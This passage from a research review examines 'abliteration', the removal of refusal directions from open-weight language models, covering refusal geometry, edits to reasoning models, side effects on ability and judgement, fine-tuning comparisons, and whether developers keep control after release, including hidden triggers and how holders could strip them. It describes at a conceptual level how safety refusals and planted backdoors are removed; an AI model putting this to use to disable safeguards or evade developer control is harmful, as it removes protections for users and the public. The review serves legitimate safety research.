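Removing several directions worked best on all eight models, but the reasons probably differ. On Gemma 2 9B, one trained direction did almost as well as several. The calculated direction seems to have failed there because it was a poor estimate, so its failure isn't evidence that refusal needs many dimensions. The results on the two Llama models better fit the view that refusal lies in several directions. Even there, the comparison is biased toward removing several directions, because a program tried many combinations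 and kept the most successful. Llama 2's default system prompt may also explain part of its result, as it did in Arditi and colleagues' tests.

### Steering refusal along one dimension

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions someone needs in order to control refusal, however many the model uses to represent it. Let $S(k)$ be the share of test prompts on which an intervention with $k$ directions succeeds and leaves the answer coherent. A behaviour has a steering dimensionality of $t$ if

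$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \ \text{ for } k \ge t$$

both when they add the directions to cause the behaviour and when they remove them to stop it. In other words, more directions help up to $t$ and make little difference after that.

They tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 3 billion, using up to five directions. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests in both models. Different calculation methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, which fits the finding that a cone contains many usable directions.

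Refusals that the prompt had asked for were harder to remove. When the prompt told the model to turn down every request, even a harmless question about nuclear fusion, removing five directions had little effect on the Llama model and made the Qwen model's answers incoherent. Removing the direction for safety refusals did not stop these refusals either. The models can thus produce much the same apology through different internal mechanisms. This limits the single-direction account as a theory of refusal, but it hardly affects someone who holds the weights, because they can delete the instruction from the prompt.

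*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as declining a question that lacks necessary details. Their directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped only partly. Yet adding any one of them to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and 93% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Some directions produced moral objections, and others produced refusals on the grounds that the model was not human.

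Removing the directions gave a very different result. On the same model, no single group's direction stopped more than 14% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while the direction pooled from all 11 groups stopped 81%. (The paper's text describes a larger effect for the safety direction on safety requests than these figures suggest.)

Geometry explains how directions can be interchangeable when someone adds them but not when someone removes them. Suppose a harmful request puts 5 units of signal along $r$, and another refusal direction $q$ has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with $r$. Adding 10 units along $q$ moves the activation 5 units along $r$, so a stronger push makes up for the poor match. Deleting $q$ takes away only 2.5 units along $q$, which leaves

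$$5 - 2.5 \times 0.5 = 3.75$$

units along $r$, or three-quarters of the original signal. Similar effects from adding directions are therefore weak evidence that one deletion will do. The success of the pooled direction is better evidence.

### Harm, subject matter and refusal

Some of the apparent dimensions of refusal may represent something else. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also cites Zhang and Sun, who split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. When two directions work in sequence, breaking either one stops the refusal, so they don't protect a model as two alternative routes would.

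The usual calculation may also pick up differences in subject between requests, such as hacking versus cooking. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried to remove the effect of subject by comparing harmful prompts in nine categories with harmless prompts on the same subjects. On a Qwen model with 2 billion weights, removing the resulting directions stopped at most one refusal out of ten, while removing directions calculated from unmatched prompts could stop all ten.

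Petrov's explanation is that matching leaves a real refusal signal that is too small to matter, because the difference between the averages was only about a tenth as long as without matching. This does not fit the standard edit, which scales the direction to length one and so removes any effect of the original length, but it could apply to an edit that skips the scaling. A short difference might also give a poor direction because random variation between prompts makes up more of it. But by Petrov's measure, one version of the matched directions captured 60% of the activation difference between refused and answered prompts on the same topic, compared with 69% for the unmatched ones. With one small model and ten test prompts for each setting, the result is a good reason to doubt the label "refusal direction" but not enough to show what the direction contains.

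The evidence suggests that removing one well-chosen direction from an ordinary chat model often eliminates most of its safety refusals. It does not show that refusal lies in a single direction, because other directions also affect refusal and removing several sometimes works much better.

### Models that reason before they answer

A chat model that answers immediately has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes its first words. A reasoning model first works through the request in a written chain of thought, and can decide at any point in it.

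Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights. They generated up to five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and up to five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed from the same chain, so the chain influences whether a model refuses. In one model that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one, the first sentence of the chain could determine whether the model refused. It consistently refused after one opening and consistently complied after another with nearly the same meaning. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, the decision to refuse or comply usually formed more gradually.

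The team then removed a refusal direction from each model. On 487 test prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate fell from 93% to between 4% and 7%, depending on where they measured the direction, and the other three models also refused far less. The edit was less successful on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, where the edited models averaged between 0.29 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Scores on difficult reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%, and one version of the edit left GPT-OSS-20B unable to finish 40% of its chains of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the edit is less reliable on reasoning models than on ordinary chat models, but they compared their results with earlier studies, not with matched models that do not reason.

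*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested the effects of the chain of thought and the activations separately. Steering a model towards compliance worked less well when the researchers made it keep its original chain, and better when they let it write a new one. A compliant chain from a steered model also influenced the answer after they turned the steering off. Refusal in these models therefore depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. A weight edit can affect both, because it is already in place while the model writes its chain, so the dependence on both protects less against editing than it might seem to.

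### Comparing older and newer releases

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) fits a change to each chosen matrix instead of deleting a direction. Its developer claims that standard abliteration usually works on older models but is often inadequate on the latest ones, and that ARA shows its advantage on these newer models. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. He edited every model with ARA and with three or four direction-based methods, giving each method the same search budget and the same limit on how far the edited model could drift from the original. A language model then judged how many of 972 held-out harmful prompts each edited model still refused.

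The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more. The direction-based column is an average over methods.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13 | +11 | +34 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1 | +5 | −26 |
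| OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | +1 | +37 | −2 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +18 | −1 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16 | +17 | +14 |

The OLMo pair fits the claim well. The two models refused about equally often before editing, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals than the older one after direction-based removal, and no more after ARA. The larger Qwen pair counts against the claim, because ARA's effectiveness fell more from the older model to the newer one than that of the direction-based methods.

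Averages also hide large differences between methods. After one direction-based method, the older OLMo model still refused 4% of the prompts and the newer one 65%, while another method left them at 27% and 42%. On Gemma 4, removing the plain difference of means did not reduce refusals. ARA lowered the same model's refusal rate to 0.6%, so someone who had tried only the first method would have badly overestimated how hard the model is to edit.

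### Why the verdict changes

The editing program begins with random trials, so two runs on the same model can produce different edits. Young repeated all ten edits of the smaller Qwen pair, and the refusal rate changed between runs by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14-point gap after ARA disappeared in the second run.

These repeats gave a standard deviation of 9.2 points for one edited model. The difference between two separately edited models varies more:

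$$\sigma_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{2} \times 9.2 \approx 13$$

A gap therefore has to be about 26 points, twice this figure, to clearly exceed the variation between runs. Only 5 of the 16 gaps in the four larger pairs were that large, counting each method separately.

Even that threshold assumes that runs vary equally at every refusal rate. They may vary less near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. Young's alternative estimate for a model with refusal rate $p$ is

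$$\sigma(p) = 0.83\,p(1-p)$$

After ARA, the newer of the two larger Qwen models refused 40% of the prompts and the older one refused 6%. The formula gives standard deviations of about 20 and 5 points for these rates and 21 points for the difference between them, so the 34-point gap is no longer twice as large as the variation. The repeats fit both assumptions about equally well. Of the gaps in the four larger pairs, only OLMo's 37-point average after direction-based removal is large compared with the variation under both assumptions.

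Several newer models refused more than their older counterparts before anyone edited them. Someone who holds the weights may care only about how many refusals remain, but a claim that newer safety training makes models harder to edit has to account for this initial difference. In the Mistral pair, the newer original refused 18 points more, but the two were almost level after direction-based removal, so the edit removed more refusal from the newer model. Subtracting the initial difference also brings the gap after direction-based removal to within three points of zero in both Qwen pairs, while OLMo's gap is still 36 points.

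Young's test prompts came from two kinds of source, 772 from public collections and 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. After direction-based removal, Gemma 4 refused 6.8 points less than Gemma 2 on the public prompts and 49.3 points more on the code prompts. The overall figure is their weighted average:

$$\frac{772 \times (-6.8) + 200 \times 49.3}{972} \approx 4.7$$

The newer Gemma model would have looked easier to edit if it had been tested only on the public prompts. OLMo's increase was 45 points on the public prompts but only 5 on the code prompts. Developers may also have trained newer models on the public collections, which would make those prompts a poor test of how a model handles unfamiliar requests.

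Someone who holds the weights can also choose the most effective edit for each model. With the best of Young's edits, the newer release kept more refusal than the older one in four of the five pairs, by 0.3 to 13 percentage points, but 26 points less in the Gemma pair. None of the five newer models still refused more than 18% of the prompts. Other people's published edits left less refusal in some of the same models: 1.4% in Qwen3.8 27B and 0.7% in OLMo 3.1, compared with 14.0% and 10.8% for Young's best. Young's results therefore measure how much refusal survived a limited search, and a more determined holder could probably remove more.

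### How researchers count refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases such as apologies. The editing program that Young used does this while it looks for a good edit, but it checks only the start of each answer. Averaged over the 42 edited models in the main comparison, this count was within half a point of the judge's, but for individual models the two differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. When Young searched the whole answer for the same phrases, the count was 8.4 points higher than the judge's, mainly because long answers that comply often include a warning near the end.

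A better measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two raters who each label 90% of answers as refusals would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is only 0.5. When Young applied the phrase search to whole answers, its agreement with the judge was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. An edit can change a model's wording enough to make the phrase search less trustworthy.

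The judge also makes mistakes. In earlier work that Young cites, its agreement with human labels was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for phrase matching, and no one has checked it against people's judgements of edited models. The organisation that developed the judge also develops OLMo, and it trained both OLMo models partly on prompts from the judge's dataset. With a second judge, the increase for OLMo after direction-based removal was still 32 points, so this connection probably does not explain the result.

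A model can also stop refusing a request without complying with it. In the four larger pairs, a separate classifier found harmful content in only 75% of the answers that the judge had not counted as refusals. Young also took only one answer per prompt and switched off the models' reasoning, so the results may not hold for newer models used with their chain of thought.

The study gives good reason to reject the claim that newer models are uniformly harder to edit, and fairly good evidence that one newer OLMo model is harder to change with direction-based edits than its predecessor. It cannot show that spread-out refusal is the cause, because the models in each pair differ in architecture and training, and ARA differs from the other methods in more than its assumptions about geometry. Young mentions a possible mechanism from work on a small OLMo 2 model, where training on refusals with more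 varied openings spread the refusal signal over more directions and made single-direction edits less effective. But Young did not measure how many directions carry refusal in any of the ten models. Testing the explanation would require that measurement for both models in a pair, repeated edits that remove one direction and then several, and human readers to check a sample of the answers.

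## What a weight edit damages or changes by accident

Deleting a refusal direction also deletes part of anything else the model writes along that direction, however many directions refusal occupies. If someone wants a model that answers everything but otherwise behaves as before, and the edit also makes it worse at mathematics or more optimistic, they have less control over the model than they would infer from its refusal rate alone.

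### Why removing one direction disturbs others

Let $r = (1, 0)$ be the direction that the holder removes, and let $q = (0.5, 0.87)$ be the direction of some other trait. Both have length one, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so $r \cdot q = 0.5$. Removing $r$ from $q$ gives

$$q' = q - r\,(r \cdot q) = (0.5, 0.87) - (0.5, 0) = (0, 0.87)$$

The second trait keeps 87% of its length, but a later layer that reads along the original $q$ loses a quarter of its signal, as in the earlier example of two refusal directions at this angle. The trait would keep 98% of its length at an angle of 80 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees.

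Chance overlap between directions is too small to explain much damage. In a residual stream as wide as Beam's, with 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5120} \approx 0.014$, so deleting one shortens the other by roughly 0.01%. The traits most at risk are those linked to refusal by training or meaning, such as caution about doubtful claims.

Directional ablation also changes the activations of harmless requests. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average activation for harmless requests had a component of 2.2 units along the refusal direction. The edit sets this component to zero for every input, but the later layers were trained with it present. David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, mention work by Marshall and colleagues that combines the removal with an added vector, because removal alone can make some models incoherent.

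### Losses of ability

In the December 2025 comparison of editing tools, Young tested three models on general knowledge, common sense and school word problems before and after each edit. Scores for knowledge and common sense never changed by more than 1.6 points. The word problems gave a wider range of results:

| Model | Unedited | Tool that searches for the best edit | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
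|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so only Yi's 18.8-point loss is far outside it. Young made each edit once, and a second run of the search could have produced a different model.

Mathematics may suffer most because a solution is a chain of steps. If an edit adds a 1% chance of error at each of 20 steps, only 82% of solutions avoid an added error ($0.99^{20} = 0.82$). Young suggests instead that the model may use some of the same components for mathematics and refusal. The two single-pass tools edited the same Yi model without this loss, so not every edit causes it. But the main comparison gives refusal rates only for the searching tool, and the other two may have removed less refusal.

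FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured both refusal and the damage from editing in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work at EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for soldiers and considers it dangerous for a model to refuse legitimate military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 such questions, and the company's 20-billion-weight model answered 3% of them. The team used an automated search to produce 24 edited versions that differed in how much they still refused. The table shows some of these versions, with each change in score given as a percentage of the unedited model's score.

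| Military questions answered | Change on military tests | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 89.6% | −8.5% | −4.1% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Removing most of the refusals did little damage to the model, but removing the last ones did a lot. In the final row, the edit was so strong that the model answered fewer questions and also did worse on the tests. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases that a heavily edited model got wrong but had got right before the edit. Its reasoning was as long as before but contained more mistakes, with no obvious pattern.

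Different abilities suffered in the two studies. Scores on school word problems, which fell in Young's comparison, hardly changed in any version of the military model. Its scores for following instructions mostly rose. Its largest loss on a general test, up to 21.8%, was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

### When the output distribution barely moves

People who edit models usually check for damage by comparing the original and edited models' predictions on harmless prompts. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token $i$ the probability $P_i$ and the edited one gives it $Q_i$, then

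$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the edited model gives them 72% and 28%, the divergence is about 0.10. Young describes values below 0.1 as excellent preservation.

FitzGerald and colleagues also tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that someone else had edited and published. Its divergence was only 0.10 on the calibration prompts used to tune the edit. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%. But its scores on seven general tests fell by 12.3% on average, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell by 27.8%. These are relative falls, so a model that scored 40% on the science test before the edit would score about 29% after it.

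Divergence was also a poor guide to lost ability in Young's results. After the search, Yi lost 18.8 points on word problems with a divergence of 0.248, while Mistral lost almost nothing with a higher divergence of 0.317. Young calculated divergence from the first token of each answer, so it can't reflect a mistake made halfway through a solution. The harmless calibration prompts may also have little in common with a hard science question.

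A model that loses a lot of ability in one area tends to lose it in others too. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for models whose safeguards someone has tampered with, uses one knowledge test as its main measure of ability. When tampering lowered that score by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. One broad test can therefore catch most serious damage, but a model that passes it may still have lost a narrower ability.

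### Optimism, confidence and doubt

An edit could change how a model judges uncertain matters without changing its scores on ability tests, which have right answers. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes by comparing Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B each with a published version that had refusal removed. The same person or group made both edited versions.

Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate about one company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. Fafuła used 60 companies, 18 weeks and five answers per case, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall. Whether a share price rises or falls over a week is nearly random, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect inclination more than skill. The original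 models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

The edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Both models in each pair read identical evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, although the market rose over the whole period. Neither the edited models nor the originals had any real skill at prediction.

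Each answer also included a confidence score and a one-sentence argument against the model's own decision. The edited models wrote longer sentences, with fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" and more such as "although". Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. The edited Qwen also predicted beyond one week much more often, and the share of its decisions with a one-week horizon fell by 42 percentage points. Repeated answers to the same case agreed about as often as before, and every answer still had the required format.

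Fafuła argues that neither general damage nor a release of inhibitions explains this, because damage should produce noise and a release of inhibitions should raise confidence in both families. The argument against damage would be stronger with a control edit, such as removing a random direction. With only two families, an effect with a random sign would go the same way in both half the time. The argument against a release of inhibitions depends heavily on Gemma's very small fall in confidence. The data clearly confirmed only one of Fafuła's three preregistered predictions, the one about optimism. The study also used only one task, in Polish, and one editor, whose exact procedure is not fully public.

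It is still good evidence that these two edited models judge differently from their originals. To find out why, Fafuła proposes measuring the overlap between the refusal direction and a direction for optimism in each model. If overlap caused the shift, the sign of the overlap should predict which way each model's judgments shifted.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) found a similarly wide effect from suppressing refusal with steering. Nearly every other kind of behaviour in the benchmark changed substantially. The one exception was GPQA, the science test on which the edited Gemma 3 did badly. The most consistent changes for the worse were in sycophancy and user retention (attempts to keep people coming back). Which behaviours changed, and in which direction, depended on the combination of method and model.

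### Agents that look for security flaws

Security researchers have a reason to remove refusal, because a model may decline vulnerability work that they have permission to do. If refusal were the main obstacle and the edit did no other harm, edited models should complete more of these tasks.

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) ran four pairs of models on 30 small tasks in a sealed environment, five times each. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) tested two newer pairs in November 2026 on 78 tasks from CVE-Bench and 120 from CyberGym. CVE-Bench uses real flaws in web applications, while in CyberGym the agent must write an input that triggers a known flaw.

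| Model | Tasks | Original succeeded | Edited version succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | David and Gervais | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | David and Gervais | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | David and Gervais | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | David and Gervais | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | CVE-Bench | 21.8% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | CyberGym | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | CVE-Bench | 29.5% | 29.5% |
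| GLM 5.3 Flash | CyberGym | 18.3% | 30.0% |

The original 31B Gemma model had not refused any of the tasks, so fewer refusals cannot explain the altered version's gains. The altered version also did better at ordinary coding. David and Gervais therefore infer a general difference between the two models, which could come from anything the altered version's makers changed. The edited Llama lost ability. It failed to use the tools properly in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original.

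In Zabihi and Pelaseyed's tests, only GLM's gain on CyberGym was statistically significant after they corrected for four comparisons, and a different result on one task would have made it non-significant. In the results they examined from versions hosted by outside companies, the original GLM solved 69 of the same 120 tasks and an edited one solved 56. The hosted models may have had different weights, and the software and grading differed, so this does not refute the first result. But it does make the gain a poor guide to what someone else running an edited GLM would get.

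A language model also read excerpts from the original models' failed attempts in 41 cases where the edited version succeeded. It labelled none of them as refusals, but it could have missed refusals in the text it did not see.

These experiments do not show that the newer edits were harmless. The 95% interval for DeepSeek on CVE-Bench runs from a loss of 12.8 points to a gain of 3.9. GLM's two versions had equal totals on CVE-Bench, but each solved three tasks that the other did not.

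### Noticing a change in the model's own activations

Removing refusal can also improve a model's performance on a task that seems unrelated to harm. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a steering vector for a concept such as bread to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised the share of injection trials in which it reported an injection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share in which it also named the concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. False reports, in trials with no injection, rose from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models gave similar results.

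The researchers suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial relies partly on the refusal mechanism. In support of this, detection again rose substantially when they fine-tuned models to affirm such states. They also traced part of the detection mechanism in Gemma to a circuit that was still present after the edit. In this circuit, some features respond to the injected vector and suppress others that produce a default answer of "no".

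A lower threshold for saying "yes" could explain the figures without any improvement in the edited model's ability to detect an injection. Suppose the internal evidence for an injection follows a bell curve, with the same spread whether or not an injection is present. If the original model's true rate of false reports were about 0.1%, which a test could easily record as zero, lowering the threshold by 1.6 standard deviations would raise the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the rate of false reports from 0.1% to 7.3%.

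Declining a harmful request and denying an internal state seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms. Overlap between their directions does not fully explain this, because the direction that best separated the concepts Gemma detected from those it missed was almost at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09). Two traits can have well-separated directions and still depend on the same later step, such as one that favours a negative answer. Anyone who checks only the angles between directions would miss this connection.

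The edited model was also more fragile. Its answers became incoherent when the researchers injected vectors at strengths they had used on the original model, so they compared both models at a lower strength.

### How much of the damage comes from careless editing

Defenders of these edits can argue that the worst results come from crude execution, such as a badly chosen direction or an edit stronger than necessary. Yi's scores support this, since it lost 18.8 points with one tool and almost none with the others. Mistakes outside the weights can also look like side effects of the edit. Fafuła found that one edited model came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions, and had to discard that run and collect the data again. The main finding of an earlier pilot, which compared models compressed by different methods, did not hold up in the clean comparison.

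Better editing methods have not eliminated the damage. The tool that damaged Yi was the most elaborate of those Young compared, and it searched for edits that reduced refusals while keeping the divergence low. Such a search protects only what it measures, and this one did not measure mathematics. FitzGerald and colleagues ran a much longer search and still found that damage grew as they removed the last refusals. A check on harmless prompts is also unlikely to protect behaviour close to refusal. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and false health claims, and answering them truthfully often requires some of the same reluctance. This may be why the military model's TruthfulQA score fell so much.

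The reply is therefore persuasive about the largest losses of ability and about removing most of a model's refusals, but it is weaker for a holder who wants to remove them all. Fafuła tested only one editor's models, so we don't know whether a more careful edit would avoid the shift towards optimism.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal, but on one measure it did more harm than directional ablation. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. They fine-tuned on either 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or a set of up to 1,000 harmless examples. Another language model rated the Llama models' answers to 100 trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while directional ablation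 barely changed them. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge showed little difference between the methods, so they did not detect the damage to written answers.

In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais got a different result when they wanted a model both to stop refusing and to do something useful. They scored three small Qwen models on permitted security tasks, general tasks and ten harmful requests. They removed directions while the models ran, without editing the weights.

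| Change to the model | Security tasks | General tasks | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.76 | 10% |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 0.72 | 10% |
| LoRA trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.83 | 13% |
| LoRA trained on harmless general tasks | 0.50 | 0.88 | 30% |

Removing one refusal direction improved performance on security tasks hardly more than removing a random direction did, but it produced many more unsafe answers. Training on security tasks improved performance a lot, with little increase in unsafe answers. Fine-tuning could also make a model less safe by accident, as the LoRA trained only on harmless general tasks tripled the share of unsafe answers. That was a rise from three to nine out of 30 answers, based on ten harmful requests for each of three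 models.

Part of the gain in security work may come from learning the form of answer that the scoring rules reward. On four repair tasks that a program could check, the security LoRA passed half, the same as the models with four directions removed. The two studies also had different aims, since Dombrowski and colleagues used small training sets meant to weaken refusal, while David and Gervais trained on the kind of work they wanted the model to do. Someone who only wants to remove refusals may damage the model less with an edit, but someone who wants it to do a particular job better has reason to train it.

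### What would show an edit to be clean

Researchers first need to compare the edit with a control that removes a random direction. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais propose that if this has the same effect as removing the chosen direction, the edit has caused general damage, and the result is no evidence that the chosen direction works better than a random one. Researchers should also compare edits that remove the same amount of refusal, repeat each edit, and test the original and edited models with identical prompts, templates and number formats.

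Tests for side effects have to cover behaviour that wasn't used to tune the edit, including long calculations, tool use, judgement under uncertainty and the model's reports about itself. Measuring divergence on calibration prompts can help reject bad edits, but low divergence cannot establish that an edit has no side effects.

Finding no significant difference is not enough either. Researchers would need to decide in advance how large a change they could tolerate, then show that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. If the two models have equal totals on $n$ tasks and disagree on a share $d$ of them, the 95% margin for the difference is roughly

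$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

GLM's two versions had different results on 6 of 78 CVE-Bench tasks, so $d = 0.077$ and the margin is about 6 points in either direction. Zabihi and Pelaseyed would have needed about 740 tasks to rule out a change of more than 2 points, assuming results differed at the same rate. Fafuła had enough decisions for a precise comparison but tested only one kind of task. Young used large tests but made each edit only once.

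## Whether the developer keeps any power that other holders lack

Once the weights are public, the developer and every other holder have the same file and can make the same edits to it. The developer's edits can have side effects too. The developer may still have things others lack, such as the training data, but it isn't obvious how much power these give over copies other people already have.

### The equality argument

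A simple argument concludes that the developer keeps no special power over a published model:

1. What a model does depends only on its weights, its input and the software that runs it.
2. On their own machine, a holder controls all of these.
3. Any model that the developer could make by changing the weights is another setting of the same numbers.
4. A holder can overwrite the numbers with any values.
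5. A holder can therefore produce every model that the developer could produce from these weights.

Let $f$ be the calculation that the software performs, and let $\Theta$ be the set of all settings that the file can hold. The models within reach are then

$$\{\, f(\theta', \cdot) : \theta' \in \Theta \,\}$$

and this set is the same whoever chooses $\theta'$. The obvious objections do little harm to the argument. Software picks tokens partly at random, but a holder controls that too. A developer who adds new layers goes outside $\Theta$, but a holder can add the same layers.

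The argument proves too much, because it also applies to someone who has never downloaded the model. Before the developer published anything, that person could have created a blank file of the same size and filled it with any numbers, so every possible setting of the weights was already available to them. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, has $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, a number with about 39 billion digits. Almost all of them are useless, so publication matters because it gives people a good place to start looking.

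It is fairer to compare costs. For a given behaviour, let $c_D$ be the least that the developer would have to spend on computing, data and labour to find suitable weights, and let $c_H$ be the least that another holder would have to spend. The equality argument shows that both can use suitable weights if they exist, but not that $c_D = c_H$. The difference hardly matters for removing refusal from an ordinary chat model, because both costs are so small, but it could be large for teaching a model a subject that its developer filtered out of the training data.

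### What the developer still has

The training data is probably the most useful thing a developer can keep. Reflection AI knows which 1.62% of its alignment teacher's demonstration conversations concerned safety, so it could change them and train again. Other holders of Beam's weights can only infer from the model's behavior what those conversations contained.

Unreleased checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, also give the developer an advantage. A developer that publishes only the finished assistant can compare the stages of training privately, as Nguyen did with OLMo's published copies. It can also subtract an earlier copy's weights from a later copy's to get the exact task vector for its safety training, which outsiders can do only when the base model is public.

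The developer has more computing power and experienced staff than most holders, but not all. A large cloud company may have more processors than a small developer, and some holders have data that the developer lacks. For example, EdgeRunner AI had veterans to write its military questions. So $c_D$ is not always lower than $c_H$.

These advantages give the developer very little power over copies already in circulation. Hadley (2026) stresses in *Guardrails Under Test* that a published model is a file nobody can recall. The developer can use its data and checkpoints to make a better version, but each holder decides whether to install it.

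### Planted secrets

A developer might try to keep some control by hiding something in the weights before release. The tested defences against editing are designed to preserve refusal, not to give the developer control after release, so what follows is inferred from how the weights work.

Decoy defences already give the developer a small advantage, because at first only the developer knows which refusal signal is false. The advantage is temporary, since repeated measurement and removal eventually overcame the decoys.

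A hidden trigger looks more promising. The developer could train the model to refuse everything after it reads a secret phrase of ten tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $(10^5)^{10} = 10^{50}$ possible phrases, too many to try one by one. Inspecting the weights may not reveal the phrase either, since GPT-6 Astra never found the triggers in Goworek and colleagues' tests.

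But the phrase would not let the developer correct the model. It would only change what a copy does when the phrase appears in its input, which the holder controls. The developer could not send the phrase to a copy on someone's laptop unless that copy read web pages or messages from outside. Using the phrase would also risk revealing it, because a holder who records inputs could look up what came just before the model changed its behaviour. Anyone who learned the phrase could then use it against anyone else's copy.

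A holder who never finds the phrase can still train the model, and it is harder to predict what would happen then. Suppose the trigger depends on one feed-forward unit that is active only when the phrase appears. If $a_t$ is the unit's activation at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what the block adds to the stream there, then the gradient for the unit's output column $w$ is

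$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \sum_t a_t\, g_t$$

On training text without the phrase, every $a_t$ is zero, so the sum is zero and training leaves the column as it was. A secret could therefore survive fine-tuning that had nothing to do with it. (Training might still change later layers so that they no longer respond.)

A secret trigger is easy to destroy if it depends on units that stay silent on all ordinary text. Those units contribute nothing to the model's ordinary answers, so a holder can delete all of them without knowing what any of them does. The developer could instead spread the trigger over units that the model uses all the time, but ordinary training would then be more likely to disturb it. A holder could also train a second model on the first model's ordinary answers. The second model may not learn the secret response, because it never occurs in those answers.

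A planted secret could make unwanted changes harder, but it could not produce a model that only the developer can alter. It would be more useful for recognising a model. If a company sold access to a copy under another name, the developer could send the secret phrase and check whether the reply identified the model. To act on the result, the developer would need a licence that forbade the sale and a court willing to enforce it.

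### Powers that come from running the model

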